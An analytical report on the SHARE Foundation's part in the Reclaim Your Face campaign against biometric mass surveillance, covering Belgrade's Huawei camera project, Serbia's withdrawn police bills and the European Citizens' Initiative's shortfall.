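# The SHARE Foundation in the Reclaim Your Face campaign and its European Citizens' Initiative

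## Who are the SHARE Foundation and EDRi, and what is Reclaim Your Face?

Reclaim Your Face is a European campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, its term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of people's faces, gait or other bodily data in public spaces. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, coordinates the campaign. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, was one of the organisations that launched it in November 2020. In 2021 and 2022, the coalition collected signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that can oblige the European Commission to respond. It also lobbied for a ban in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Serbia is not an EU member, so its citizens could not sign the initiative, but the campaign regularly pointed to the Huawei cameras in Belgrade as a warning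 to the rest of Europe.

### SHARE and EDRi

SHARE began with conferences on internet culture and activism in Belgrade in 2011 and 2012 and in Beirut in 2012. Each drew more than 1,000 people, and in 2012 the organisers founded a non-profit to give their activism a permanent base, as SHARE recounted in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2017). Its main fields, according to SHARE Foundation's *About us*, are freedom of expression online, data privacy, digital security and open access to knowledge. Lawyers, IT specialists, artists and journalists work there, which helps explain why its work ranges from comments on draft laws to a documentary film about Huawei in Belgrade.

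Before it began working on surveillance cameras, SHARE had, by its own account, defeated a Serbian government proposal from late 2014 to block and filter the internet through amendments to the Law on Games of Chance. SHARE led the civil society opposition, and the provisions were dropped from the bill. In 2017 it set up an emergency response team that gives online media and civil society groups free legal and technical help, and in 2020 it co-founded a network of digital rights groups across Southeast Europe. Its director is the lawyer Danilo Krivokapić. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Danilo Krivokapić*, he founded Thousands of Cameras (#hiljadekamera), the initiative against facial recognition in Belgrade. Filip Milošević spoke for SHARE at the launch of Reclaim Your Face. Ana Martinović, a human rights litigator who has worked at the European Court of Human Rights, has described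 the campaign's later course.

EDRi was founded in June 2002. It had 35 member organisations in 2010, 44 when Reclaim Your Face began, and has more than 50 today. SHARE joined in March 2017. Groups from outside the EU can join. Under the current rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, they qualify if their country is within the geographical scope of the Council of Europe or is a candidate for EU membership, and Serbia meets both conditions. An applicant now starts as an affiliate, needs recommendations from three existing members, and becomes a full member if the General Assembly approves it by simple majority. Members vote in that assembly and have an equal say in the network's political positions. The Brussels office monitors EU policy for them and provides travel money and training. In return, they pay an annual fee, support EDRi's campaigns as far as they can, and tell the Brussels office when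 they lobby at EU level.

Working with EDRi gives SHARE, a Serbian group, a way into EU politics, where Serbian citizens have no vote. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation*, Martinović called EDRi's support "invaluable" because EDRi had channels for spreading SHARE's message and was already in Brussels.

### How live facial recognition works

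Live facial recognition works on a video stream. Software finds the faces in each frame, then straightens and scales them. A neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of photographs, turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. These lists should be similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The system compares the new template with those in a database, for instance of wanted people, and calculates a similarity score for each. If a score passes a threshold chosen by the operator, the system reports a possible match. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people in the database but also causes more false alarms. Police can also run the same steps on recordings, which is called retrospective facial recognition.

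Unlocking a phone uses much the same technique for a different task, called verification. The phone checks the user's claim to be the owner against one stored template. In identification, the person has made no claim about who they are, so the system has to search a whole database for a match.

The difference affects error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A phone that makes one comparison will almost never unlock for the wrong person. But a police system might compare each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the maximum in an Italian police tender described in Reclaim Your Face's *News*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per passer-by is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If 50,000 people cross a square in a day, the system would produce about 500 false alerts.

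### The argument for a ban

A facial recognition system looking for one person must make a template of every face it detects before it can rule anyone out. The campaign therefore counts live recognition in public places as mass surveillance, even when the police are looking for only a few suspects. Reclaim Your Face's *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane* defines biometric mass surveillance as any monitoring, tracking or other processing of biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner". The fuller definition in EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* specifies that the processing takes place on a large scale and without the control or knowledge of passers-by, and it applies even if the operator later discards the data. The definition does not cover unlocking one's own phone.

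The words "arbitrarily-targeted" extend the term beyond cameras that scan everybody. As one example, EDRi says that police in Slovenia combined facial recognition with surveillance of social media profiles in 2020 to target people at legitimate protests. The definition applies to both companies and the state.

In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, published six months before the launch, EDRi staff members Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) make the case for a ban. They start from Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows a law to limit a right only if the limit is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. Courts judge proportionality by weighing what a measure achieves against the harm it does, so safeguards such as rules on storage or access can help justify a measure by reducing the harm. But no safeguards can justify a measure that violates the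 essence of a right. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that blanket biometric surveillance does this because it treats everyone as a potential suspect without any ground for suspicion.

Much of the support for this comes from rulings about other kinds of data. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Applying that reasoning to faces in a street relies on a contestable analogy. The paper also relies on *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the same court found the blanket retention of communications metadata disproportionate but, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, held that it left the essence of privacy intact.

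Independently of this point, Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that cameras the authorities buy for one purpose can then be used for another, and that people get used to them. Facial recognition makes more errors with people of colour, especially women of colour, but they do not want better software as the remedy, because a system that recognised everyone equally well would be a more effective tool for profiling. They also note that by May 2020 at least 15 European countries, including Serbia, had experimented with such technologies in public spaces, while data protection authorities lacked the money and political backing to stop unlawful uses. They see a plain ban as the solution to this failure of case-by-case supervision.

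The clearest example of how far the ban would reach is a school. In 2019 the regional authority around Marseille wanted facial recognition at the entrance of the Ampère high school, to keep out strangers and speed up entry. Jakubowska and Naranjo accept the aim but reject the means, as the French data protection authority did, because identity badges would be enough and because pupils, who depend on the school, cannot freely consent. They conclude that no safeguard would make the system lawful. Yet a gate that admits enrolled pupils is much closer to verification than a camera searching a crowd is, so the ban they want does not simply follow the technical line between verification and identification.

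It would still let police use biometric technology against a particular suspect if a clear law allowed it, they had individual grounds for suspicion, and they had first carried out a data protection impact assessment, a legally required study of the risks. An independent authority would have to approve and oversee the use, and the police would have to keep the data secure.

### The argument for regulated use

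Governments and police forces that want facial recognition defend it on grounds of public safety. No officer can remember thousands of faces, and a camera at a station might pick out a wanted person or a missing child in time for somebody to act. Supporters would regulate facial recognition like other intrusive police powers, by restricting its purposes, controlling who goes on the watchlist, and requiring police to delete what they do not need. The European Commission leaned towards regulation in its White Paper on artificial intelligence of February 2020. It proposed classing remote biometric identification as "high risk" and requiring checks that systems meet set standards, but it did not propose a ban. Serbia's police legislation of 2022 would have limited the storage of face images to 72 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance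 act*.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the people who are not on any list. If the system deletes their templates at once, a supporter of regulation can say they have lost very little. EDRi answers that they have lost their anonymity, cannot know what happens to the data, and may stay away from a demonstration as a result. The campaign states that last effect more confidently than the evidence supports. Jakubowska and Naranjo rely heavily on a 1983 judgment in which the German Constitutional Court reasoned that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay at home. This is plausible, but the court's reasoning does not measure how people behave. The public safety case also has a gap, since their paper cites research in which even supporters of ordinary CCTV struggled to show that it prevents crime.

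EDRi argues more convincingly that legal limits are easier to change than cameras are to remove. Once the cameras are installed, a parliament can extend a 72-hour storage period by amending one article.

### The launch and the coalition

Twelve organisations founded the Reclaim Your Face coalition. Seven of them announced the campaign on 12 November 2020: the Hermes Center from Italy, Homo Digitalis from Greece, Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, Iuridicum Remedium from Czechia, SHARE from Serbia, the international group Access Now, and EDRi. The campaign's launch statement listed the other five: Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, the Chaos Computer Club, the Panoptykon Foundation and La Quadrature du Net.

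Digital Watch's *European NGOs launch ‘Reclaim Your Face’ campaign against facial recognition* reported three demands from the coalition: that authorities and companies disclose which systems they used and why, that biometric mass surveillance be banned, and that people's free will and free choices be respected. The last is harder to turn into law. The coalition addressed local and national authorities first, and urged the Commission, which was still considering its options, to take the need for a ban seriously. This suited SHARE, which could put the same demands to the Serbian government without waiting for any EU law.

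In his statement for SHARE, Milošević called public spaces and organised dissent "crucial for all major political progress in Serbia" and said that biometric mass surveillance threatened people's ability to organise. Laura Carrer of the Hermes Center, in the same announcement, objected to a technology that reduces people to data and sorts them unfairly. Milošević's point is more political, and better data protection would not fully answer it, because a government that obeyed every rule on storage could still learn who had come to a demonstration.

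EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) described work the national groups had already begun when they joined. The Hermes Center had helped journalists expose a facial recognition system in Como. Homo Digitalis had filed complaints with the Greek data protection authority. Bits of Freedom had built a stalking tool from Amazon's recognition software and a public livestream to show how easily anyone could do it. SHARE was asking people in Belgrade to photograph and locate smart cameras. The launch statement called this a comprehensive mapping of all the city's live facial recognition cameras, but volunteers were still adding cameras the following March, according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s civil society resistance against mass surveillance*.

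The campaign kept this arrangement and called itself decentralised. EDRi staff in Brussels coordinated it and ran the website and newsletter. Reclaim Your Face's *Transparency* gave lead organisations authority to represent the campaign in their own countries or regions, and they contributed staff time and materials. Other groups could join with a lighter commitment. The campaign offered "supportive" partners specific activities and help with running it locally, and "consultative" partners an advisory role that suited groups with little capacity (Reclaim Your Face, 2021). The website listed both kinds of partner, so the organisations on the list may have done very different amounts of work.

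The coalition's leading group grew from 12 to 22 organisations, probably by January 2021 and certainly by March, and the later growth came from partners. A January 2021 press release, carried in EUbusiness' *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021), put the coalition at 22 groups. Later that month, EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) counted over 30, more than half of them from outside EDRi's own network. The campaign's count at the end of March was the first of these to separate the two categories, with 22 lead organisations and 32 partners. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives the figure of 76, which matches the 22 leads and 54 partners listed on the campaign website. The partners included a trade union federation, football supporters, and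 Roma and LGBTQ+ groups, so the campaign reached well beyond digital rights specialists. Its claim that all 76 organisations came from EU member states is wrong, since the list includes organisations from Britain, Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia, as well as SHARE.

SHARE was a lead organisation from the start. It co-signed EDRi's launch article, represented the campaign in Serbia through Thousands of Cameras, and made the Huawei documentary shown on the campaign's website. Its part in European-level decisions is much harder to establish, because the campaign's published accounts credit that work to the group as a whole. The founding groups met every two weeks to plan strategy, and the lead organisations coordinated research with EDRi's Brussels office. Jakubowska and Naranjo cite SHARE's reporting on Belgrade in their May 2020 paper but do not name SHARE among the main contributors,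 though it may have been one of the 28 organisations in the consultation.

The figures for an early petition, which was separate from the citizens' initiative and had no legal force, are similarly uncertain. In January 2021, EDRi reported almost 14,000 signatures for a campaign petition available in Serbian and four other languages. SHARE Foundation's *Request to ban biometric surveillance enters European Parliament procedure* reported close to 15,000 for a petition that SHARE said it had launched itself. BIZLife's *More than 1,000 cameras in Belgrade, petition against biometric surveillance launched* reported that the petition was titled "Don't film my face" in Serbia and called on the government and parliament to ban the technology. The totals are close enough that both organisations may have been counting the same signatures, in which case the number who signed in Serbia is unknown.

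## How did Belgrade become a European case, and did European pressure help in Serbia?

Belgrade became a European case because SHARE collected detailed evidence about a surveillance system that the Serbian government refused to describe. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) could cite camera models, mapped locations and two failed data protection impact assessments. European pressure may have helped to stop the 2021 police bill that would have legalised the system, but there is stronger evidence that domestic politics and a coming election did. In 2026 a source at the Interior Ministry said that it had installed two facial recognition programs, so the pressure may not have kept the technology out of the ministry.

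### How SHARE documented the cameras

The cameras belong to the Safe City project, also called Safe Society, which the Interior Ministry runs with Huawei. *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a paper by SHARE staff that the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published in May 2021, traces the project back to a 2009 agreement between Serbia and China on economic and technical cooperation. The government began negotiating with Huawei in 2011, and the ministry signed a memorandum with the company in 2014. Few people outside government had reason to notice the project until early 2019, when the interior minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations in Belgrade, able to recognise faces and number plates.

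In February 2019 SHARE filed a freedom of information request asking where the cameras would go, how the ministry had chosen the locations and how it had bought the equipment. The ministry refused, partly because it said the procurement documents were confidential. Huawei, however, had published a case study of the project on its website, with technical details of the system and the dates of its deals with the ministry. SHARE publicised the case study in March, and the page disappeared from Huawei's site the next day, as Krivokapić recalls in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*. An archived copy survives. The episode made the ministry's claim of confidentiality look weak, since its own supplier had been advertising the project.

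SHARE then asked residents to find the cameras. The Thousands of Cameras website, with a map of the locations, opened in May 2020. In two months volunteers found twice as many smart cameras as were on the official police list, and by late July they had verified 689, according to EDRi's *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020). By 20 March 2021 the map had 1,055 cameras at 473 locations, while the ministry's website listed 243 locations. Much of this happened under pandemic restrictions. Activists put stickers on camera poles with QR codes linking to the site. A crowdfunding appeal that offered campaign streetwear raised more than a million dinars, about €9,000.

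Volunteers could record where a camera stood and what model it was, but not whether the ministry ran recognition software on the video. The best evidence on that came from the ministry, because a new law forced it to put its plans in writing.

The Law on Personal Data Protection, modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in August 2019. It required the ministry to assess the risks of the system and submit the assessment to the data protection commissioner, an independent regulator. The ministry sent its first assessment in September. Statewatch's *Serbia* reported that SHARE and two other Serbian groups, Partners for Democratic Change Serbia and the Belgrade Center for Security Policy, concluded in a published analysis that it failed to meet the legal conditions. The commissioner also found the assessment inadequate.

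The ministry's second attempt, in April 2020, revealed that the police would have 8,100 cameras, including some on uniforms and vehicles. The system would detect the face of everyone walking through a covered area, and the police would use it for "profiling", a word the ministry did not explain. The commissioner rejected this version too, saying that the ministry had still not delivered the required documents and had no legal basis for processing biometric data from cameras in public spaces.

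The ministry could meet the second objection by having parliament pass a law. But SHARE itself argued that scanning everyone in public is disproportionate and therefore unconstitutional, so an ordinary statute could not make it lawful. The two positions led to the same conclusion while Serbia had no such statute, but to different conclusions once the ministry drafted one.

### What campaigners and MEPs used Belgrade to argue

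In July 2020, EDRi featured SHARE's ten-minute documentary about the cameras. The participants included EDRi staff member Ella Jakubowska and the Serbian data protection authority. At the launch of Reclaim Your Face that November, SHARE presented the cameras as a threat to protest.

In the May 2021 paper, SHARE's staff used Belgrade to argue for a stricter EU law. The AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April, would ban police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for terrorism and serious crime. SHARE's staff wanted the Commission to replace this with a "comprehensive and indefinite ban". They pointed out that Serbia had copied the EU's data protection rules almost word for word, and that the ministry had kept installing cameras after the commissioner rejected its assessments. If rules like the EU's had not stopped the ministry, other governments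 might get around them too.

By the paper's own account, the cameras seemed to be working mainly as traditional video surveillance. On 10 May 2021 a senior ministry official, Slobodan Nedeljković, told a parliamentary hearing that facial recognition was not in use, partly because the commissioner had found no legal basis for it. If he was telling the truth, the copied rules had failed to stop the installation of the cameras but had helped prevent the use of facial recognition, their most intrusive function.

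On 27 April 2021, five MEPs from four political groups wrote to Serbia's interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin. All five belonged to the delegation that meets members of the Serbian parliament. Their letter, published as Viola von Cramon's *Open letter to Serbian Ministry of Interior on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), listed Huawei camera models and storage systems and cited the two failed assessments. They asked how much the ministry had spent, how many cameras it had installed, whether facial recognition was running, and whether the government planned new data protection legislation within a year. They argued that the system was neither necessary nor proportionate in a city with little crime. They did not mention SHARE, though the project's scale and the two failed assessments were central to SHARE's earlier publications.

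Some of the claims became stronger as they were repeated. The MEPs wrote of about 8,000 cameras and other devices "with facial recognition capabilities", whereas SHARE's staff had described the 8,100 in the second assessment only as cameras of different types. The letter and the paper warned that Belgrade could become the first European city with cameras of this kind covering nearly all its public space. A map of 473 locations does not show coverage on that scale, so the warning was based on the ministry's plans.

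Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green MEP who had signed the letter, visited Serbia in early 2022. In an interview with European Western Balkans, *Delbos-Corfield*, she called Belgrade "an extreme example", mainly because of the secrecy. She acknowledged that the rules of the time allowed EU countries to use surveillance cameras for security, but said they could not put them in every street without an explanation. This argument for transparency is narrower than the campaign's case for a ban. She also wanted to know how Serbia had paid Huawei and whether anyone in China could see the footage.

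She got very little from the visit. The commissioner told her there were no facial recognition devices, but he could not answer many of her questions, and she had seen no technical proof. She said the Serbian authorities ignored everything she asked about the cameras. Later stages of Serbia's accession talks would give the EU more chances to press for answers, she said, but "we are not there yet". The visit also served to build ties between the European Greens and a Serbian green-left opposition group, which gave the government an easy reason to treat her as a partisan critic.

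### September 2021: the first draft law

In August 2021 a Draft Law on Internal Affairs appeared on the ministry's website. It would have replaced the Law on Police and allowed the police to use software that detects and recognises faces automatically. Bojan Elek, who coordinated the civil society groups following this part of the accession talks, said the ministry had given no notice and that the government's own plan had provided only for amendments to the old law. Civic Space Watch's *SERBIA* (2021) reports his complaint and the view of Rodoljub Šabić, a former data protection commissioner, that the police could use the software "whenever they want and in relation to whomever they want".

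The consultation lasted three weeks by SHARE's count, with only five days of public debates in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Niš. Krivokapić says SHARE discovered the consultation when it was about to close. On 17 September EDRi wrote to the government and to the interior and justice ministries that the biometric provisions were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. SHARE submitted its legal comments on 18 September, the day the debate ended, and asked for a moratorium. Three days later, SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* reported the reactions, including Delbos-Corfield's call for the government to withdraw the biometric articles at once. On 22 September the warnings appeared in the Italian news agency ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021). Vulin withdrew the whole bill on 23 September.

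SHARE claimed the result as a victory. In *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*, an article for its European network, EDRi, it wrote that the success would have been impossible without its community and international partners, and that MEPs had put pressure on the government. The dates are compatible with this. Krivokapić said the government pulled the bill back "in two days", which fits the interval between SHARE's article and the withdrawal, though domestic critics had been attacking the draft for at least a week.

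Vulin explained the decision differently. He said President Aleksandar Vučić had asked him to withdraw the bill, and he called this his "personal defeat". He claimed that Western intelligence services were using media, NGOs and political parties to prepare violent protests in Serbia. He offered no evidence for this and did not mention the MEPs. The statement is still informative because Vulin, who wanted the law, admitted that the president had overruled him, and because the danger he described was unrest at home.

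Serbia was also preparing for national elections, which took place in April 2022. Toskić Cvetinović mentions them in *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* when she reports Vučić's explanation that the political moment was wrong for the law. She runs Partners for Democratic Change Serbia, one of the groups that had worked with SHARE on the first impact assessment, so she had no obvious motive to play down what activists achieved. The bill had other unpopular parts, which would have punished people for publishing data on police officers and replaced the surnames on uniforms with codes.

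These explanations are compatible. SHARE and its allies helped turn an obscure consultation into a public controversy, and the election made controversy politically risky for Vučić. How much the MEPs contributed is less clear. Serbian authorities had not been answering their questions about the cameras, and a warning from Brussels probably mattered most because the Serbian media could report it.

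The European Commission had more influence than individual MEPs, since it manages Serbia's path to membership. Its spokesperson Ana Pisonero told Gomez, in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?*, that after talks with the EU Serbia had paused the processing of biometric data until it amended the relevant legislation. Her statement is the most direct evidence that European pressure had some effect, although it comes from an EU official, and Nedeljković had credited the Serbian commissioner. It concerns the use of the cameras and does not explain why Vučić stopped the bill. The pause also fell short of the ban SHARE wanted, because the ministry could start processing the data once parliament had passed a suitable law.

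In her interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Ana Martinović describes more precisely how Europe helped the campaign. The Serbian bills came up while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, so Commission officials and MEPs were already deeply involved in the subject. SHARE did not have to persuade them that facial recognition mattered, and it could reach them through EDRi. This explains how SHARE got a reaction from an MEP within days. Nothing Vučić or Vulin is known to have said suggests that this reaction influenced Vučić. Martinović also credits SHARE's persistence since 2019, which is easier to confirm.

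### The second draft and the official account of the cameras

The ministry tried again in December 2022 with a new, more specific Draft Law on Internal Affairs and a companion bill on data processing. According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, the police could run live searches limited to particular locations or people. They could also search recordings to identify someone or to trace the movements of a person already identified. SHARE rejected the limits as insufficient because even a targeted live search scans every passer-by.

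Elek told the newspaper *Politika* that the draft was a reworked version of the old one and would produce a police force tailored to the ruling party. Biometric Update reported that the Professional Association of the Police welcomed the draft and warned against giving it political connotations. The association noted that EU countries had long been debating facial recognition too.

The government withdrew the second draft on 26 December, this time on the initiative of Prime Minister Ana Brnabić, who promised broad consultations. In *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*, SHARE thanked its activists and partners for the "victory". It reported that experts and members of the public had objected to several of the proposed police powers, and that the ministry had extended the consultation at the request of civic organisations. It did not mention MEPs. The case for a domestic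 explanation is therefore stronger than in 2021.

Neither withdrawal brought the moratorium that SHARE wanted, and the cameras stayed up. The government said it had acquired no facial recognition software and used the cameras as ordinary video surveillance. In SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*, Krivokapić relayed the same information from the ministry and put the total at over a thousand cameras in 600 locations.

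There were reasons for doubt. After protests in 2021, people received fines by post that cited video footage as the means of identifying them. Some said the police had never checked their identity at the scene. The broadcaster RFE/RL saw dozens of these fines. They do not prove that the police used software, because officers may have recognised people on the recordings. But the ministry also tried that year to buy Griffeye, a Swedish image-analysis program with facial recognition, and intended to use it immediately, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*. The data protection authority said that this would break Serbian law.

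### Facial recognition without a law

A third Draft Law on Internal Affairs went to public debate from 3 to 24 April 2026. The National Convention on the European Union, a civil society platform that follows the accession talks, complained in its *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) that only ministry staff had sat on the working group that wrote the draft, and that the public had just 14 working days to study nearly 300 articles. EU pressure now favoured a new police law, because Serbia had promised to adopt one in return for money from the EU's Growth Plan, and the grace period for doing so ended in June 2026. The convention objected that the EU was supposed to judge how Serbia adopted the law as well as whether it did.

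The new draft does not mention biometric technologies. The ministry removed them because of public outcry over earlier versions, according to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), which reproduces an article by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN). This is probably the best evidence that the campaign had a lasting effect on legislation. But it covers only the police law, and the ministry opened debate on a separate bill on personal data in police work at the same time. The convention also objected to a power in the main draft that would let the minister restrict movement and access to public places during a "large-scale disturbance of public order". That power could affect the freedom to protest, SHARE's original concern, even without cameras.

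The same article reports that the ministry has bought and installed two facial recognition programs, FindFace from the Russian company NtechLab and NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC. Both can compare faces with a database almost instantly. FindFace can also send live alerts, and it can trace whom a person meets by searching footage for people who appear with them.

BIRN relies on an anonymous source in the ministry, who said both programs were operational. Some earlier evidence supports the claim. The ministry's procurement plan for 2019 included an "NEC facial recognition system", though the ministry never published a tender. That year Qurium, a technology non-profit, found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in 2020 a co-founder of NtechLab named Serbia as a country where the company had clients. Neither piece of evidence about FindFace identifies the ministry as the customer, and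 the ministry did not respond to requests for comment. It is also unclear when the ministry installed the programs and whether it has connected them to the Huawei cameras on Belgrade's streets.

Other public bodies have been buying similar equipment. BIRN found 61 purchases of surveillance equipment and software in procurement records for 2022 and 2023. The purchases were worth more than €17 million, and some of the products could detect or recognise faces. In a further investigation, published in March 2026 and summarised in Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns*, BIRN counted thousands of devices bought over five years, many of them for schools, hospitals and public transport.

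If the ministry source is right, the claim of victory is true of the law but not of the technology. SHARE and its allies helped defeat two attempts to legalise biometric surveillance, so by SHARE's reading of Serbian law any use of it in public spaces remains illegal. But nobody can challenge its use until someone discovers it, and the commissioner has depended on what the ministry tells him. A supporter of regulation could fairly reply that the second draft would at least have limited searches and storage. SHARE can reasonably answer that the ministry installed the cameras before it had a valid impact assessment and sought recognition software before it had a law, so there was little reason to expect it to respect the limits in a new one.

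## What did the citizens' initiative ask for, and why did it fall short?

The citizens' initiative asked the European Commission to propose a law banning biometric mass surveillance across the EU. It needed a million signatures and ended with 78,092, or 7.8% of the target, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* The campaign has stressed that it refused to use targeted advertising on social media. This probably reduced the number of signatures, but the campaign had little money for advertisements anyway, and its partners had too few supporters to reach a million. SHARE promoted the initiative in Serbia, where only people with an EU nationality could sign it.

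### How a citizens' initiative works

A European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) starts with at least seven EU citizens who live in seven different member states. They register their proposal with the Commission, which has two months to check it. The main test is whether the Commission has the power to propose a law on the subject. *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative* (Franzoso, 2025) says this is often the hardest condition to meet. The organisers then have six months to start collecting signatures and normally 12 months to finish.

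A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million signatures in total and a minimum number in at least seven member states. Each country's minimum is the number of MEPs it elects multiplied by the total number of MEPs. Germany had 96 of the 705 MEPs in 2021, so its minimum was 96 × 705 = 67,680. The European Commission's *Minimum numbers of signatories for initiatives registered on or after 16/07/2024* also lists the earlier thresholds. The seven smallest national minimums at the time added up to only 36,660, so the million was much harder to reach.

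Organisers who collect enough signatures have three months to send them to the national authorities, which have another three months to verify them, in full or by sampling. The organisers then have three months to submit the initiative. The Commission must meet the organisers within a month, Parliament holds a public hearing, and within six months the Commission must say what it will do and why.

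The Commission does not have to propose a law in response to a successful initiative. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019, after the organisers of One of Us, an initiative against EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, challenged the Commission's refusal to act. Still, Right2Water, the first initiative to meet all the conditions, contributed to a revision of the EU's drinking water rules.

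### What the initiative asked for, and who its organisers were

The organisers submitted the first version of their initiative on 15 October 2020, four weeks before the campaign's public launch. The Commission replied that it could not register all of it, because an ECI can only request proposals for legislation and the organisers had also asked for a recommendation, infringement procedures and a research programme. They submitted an amended version on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021.

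In the registered text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the organisers ask the Commission to "strictly regulate" biometric technologies. In particular, they ask for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. The ban would apply to companies and public bodies, and to both trials and permanent systems. The word "unlawful" leaves some room for argument, since a government could authorise its cameras by law and then deny that the ban covered them. The organisers' annex is firmer, calling for EU law to prohibit biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible spaces, including online, on the grounds that they lead to inherently disproportionate surveillance.

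The annex also suggested four accompanying measures, which the Commission excluded from the registration because they were not requests for legislation. The Commission said that if it proposed a law, it could take some of them into account, including guidance for member states and a role for data protection authorities. These did not include the organisers' request that the Commission stop funding research into biometric mass surveillance.

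SHARE was a lead organisation in the campaign but had no formal role in the initiative, and the registration decision does not mention it. The Commission addressed the decision to a group of organisers represented by Diego Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini. Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of support form for the European Citizens' Initiative* lists email addresses for them at EDRi and the Hermes Center. SHARE is absent because the required organisers are individual EU citizens living in seven member states, and a resident of Belgrade cannot count towards the seven.

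### The timetable and the signatures

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to close on 16 February 2022. Two days after the opening, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19.2.2021 on the extension of the periods* (2021) moved the deadline to 1 May 2022. In June 2021 the Commission extended it by another three months, to 1 August 2022. An emergency EU law allowed such extensions when restrictions in at least a quarter of member states, or in states with more than 35% of the EU's population, seriously hampered publicity and collecting signatures on paper. In April 2021, seven member states reported national confinement measures and 12 reported local ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/944* (2021). The organisers therefore had about 17 and a half months to collect signatures.

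They collected more than half of their signatures in the first six weeks. On 1 April 2021, a coalition of 52 organisations wrote to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, in *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), that over 43,500 people had signed. SHARE was not among the letter's signatories. Taking 43,500 as the figure for that day, collection then slowed by about 93%:

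| Period | Days | Signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February to 1 April 2021 | 43 | 43,500 | 1,012 |
| 1 April 2021 to 1 August 2022 | 487 | 34,592 | 71 |
| Whole period | 530 | 78,092 | 147 |
| Needed to reach the target | 530 | 1,000,000 | 1,887 |

Even if the campaign had kept up its opening pace until the extended deadline, it would have collected only about 536,000 signatures.

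Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany, where the Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage led the campaign. That was 38% of the European total but only about 44% of Germany's minimum. The initiative never reached the stage where national authorities verify signatures, so the final figure includes any that they would have rejected.

The result was fairly typical of a failed initiative. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2023) counts 29 initiatives that closed without enough support between January 2020 and November 2023. Seventeen of them collected fewer than 50,000 signatures, and five, including Reclaim Your Face, collected between 50,000 and 100,000. O'Sullivan's *Why EU direct democracy has struggled to take off* reports that only 14 of 125 registered initiatives have reached the threshold since 2012.

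### Why it fell short

The pandemic explains little of the shortfall, although it kept volunteers off the streets. More than 90% of the signatures for all ECIs since 2020 were collected online. Three of the initiatives that received pandemic extensions passed a million signatures, including Stop Finning, a campaign against the shark fin trade whose collection period overlapped with that of Reclaim Your Face for almost a year. Reclaim Your Face also had its best weeks in February and March 2021, when many member states were under restrictions. It later trained more than 80 volunteers and collected paper signatures in cities including Prague, Athens and Rome, but never came close to its early pace.

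The personal data requirement was probably a bigger obstacle. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* explains that citizens of Germany, France and seven other countries had to give their full address and date of birth, while everyone else had to give an identification number. People's reluctance to provide such data was among the difficulties that ECI organisers mentioned most often in a European Commission survey.

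The requirement to give personal data may have hurt a privacy campaign more than others, since its natural supporters are the people most worried about their data. EDRi tried to reassure them with an encrypted database and a collection system certified by Germany's information security office. But every successful initiative also had to ask for personal data, so the requirement cannot explain most of the shortfall.

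Reclaim Your Face attributed the shortfall to its refusal to use targeted advertising on social media. It rejected these "surveillance ads", as it called them, because they depend on tracking people. In its closing statement, the campaign wrote that only six initiatives had ever reached a million signatures and that all six had used such advertising, but it gave no source for the claim about the six. EDRi's earlier *Who, What, Why?* had said only that the campaign differed from "most other ECIs" in not using it.

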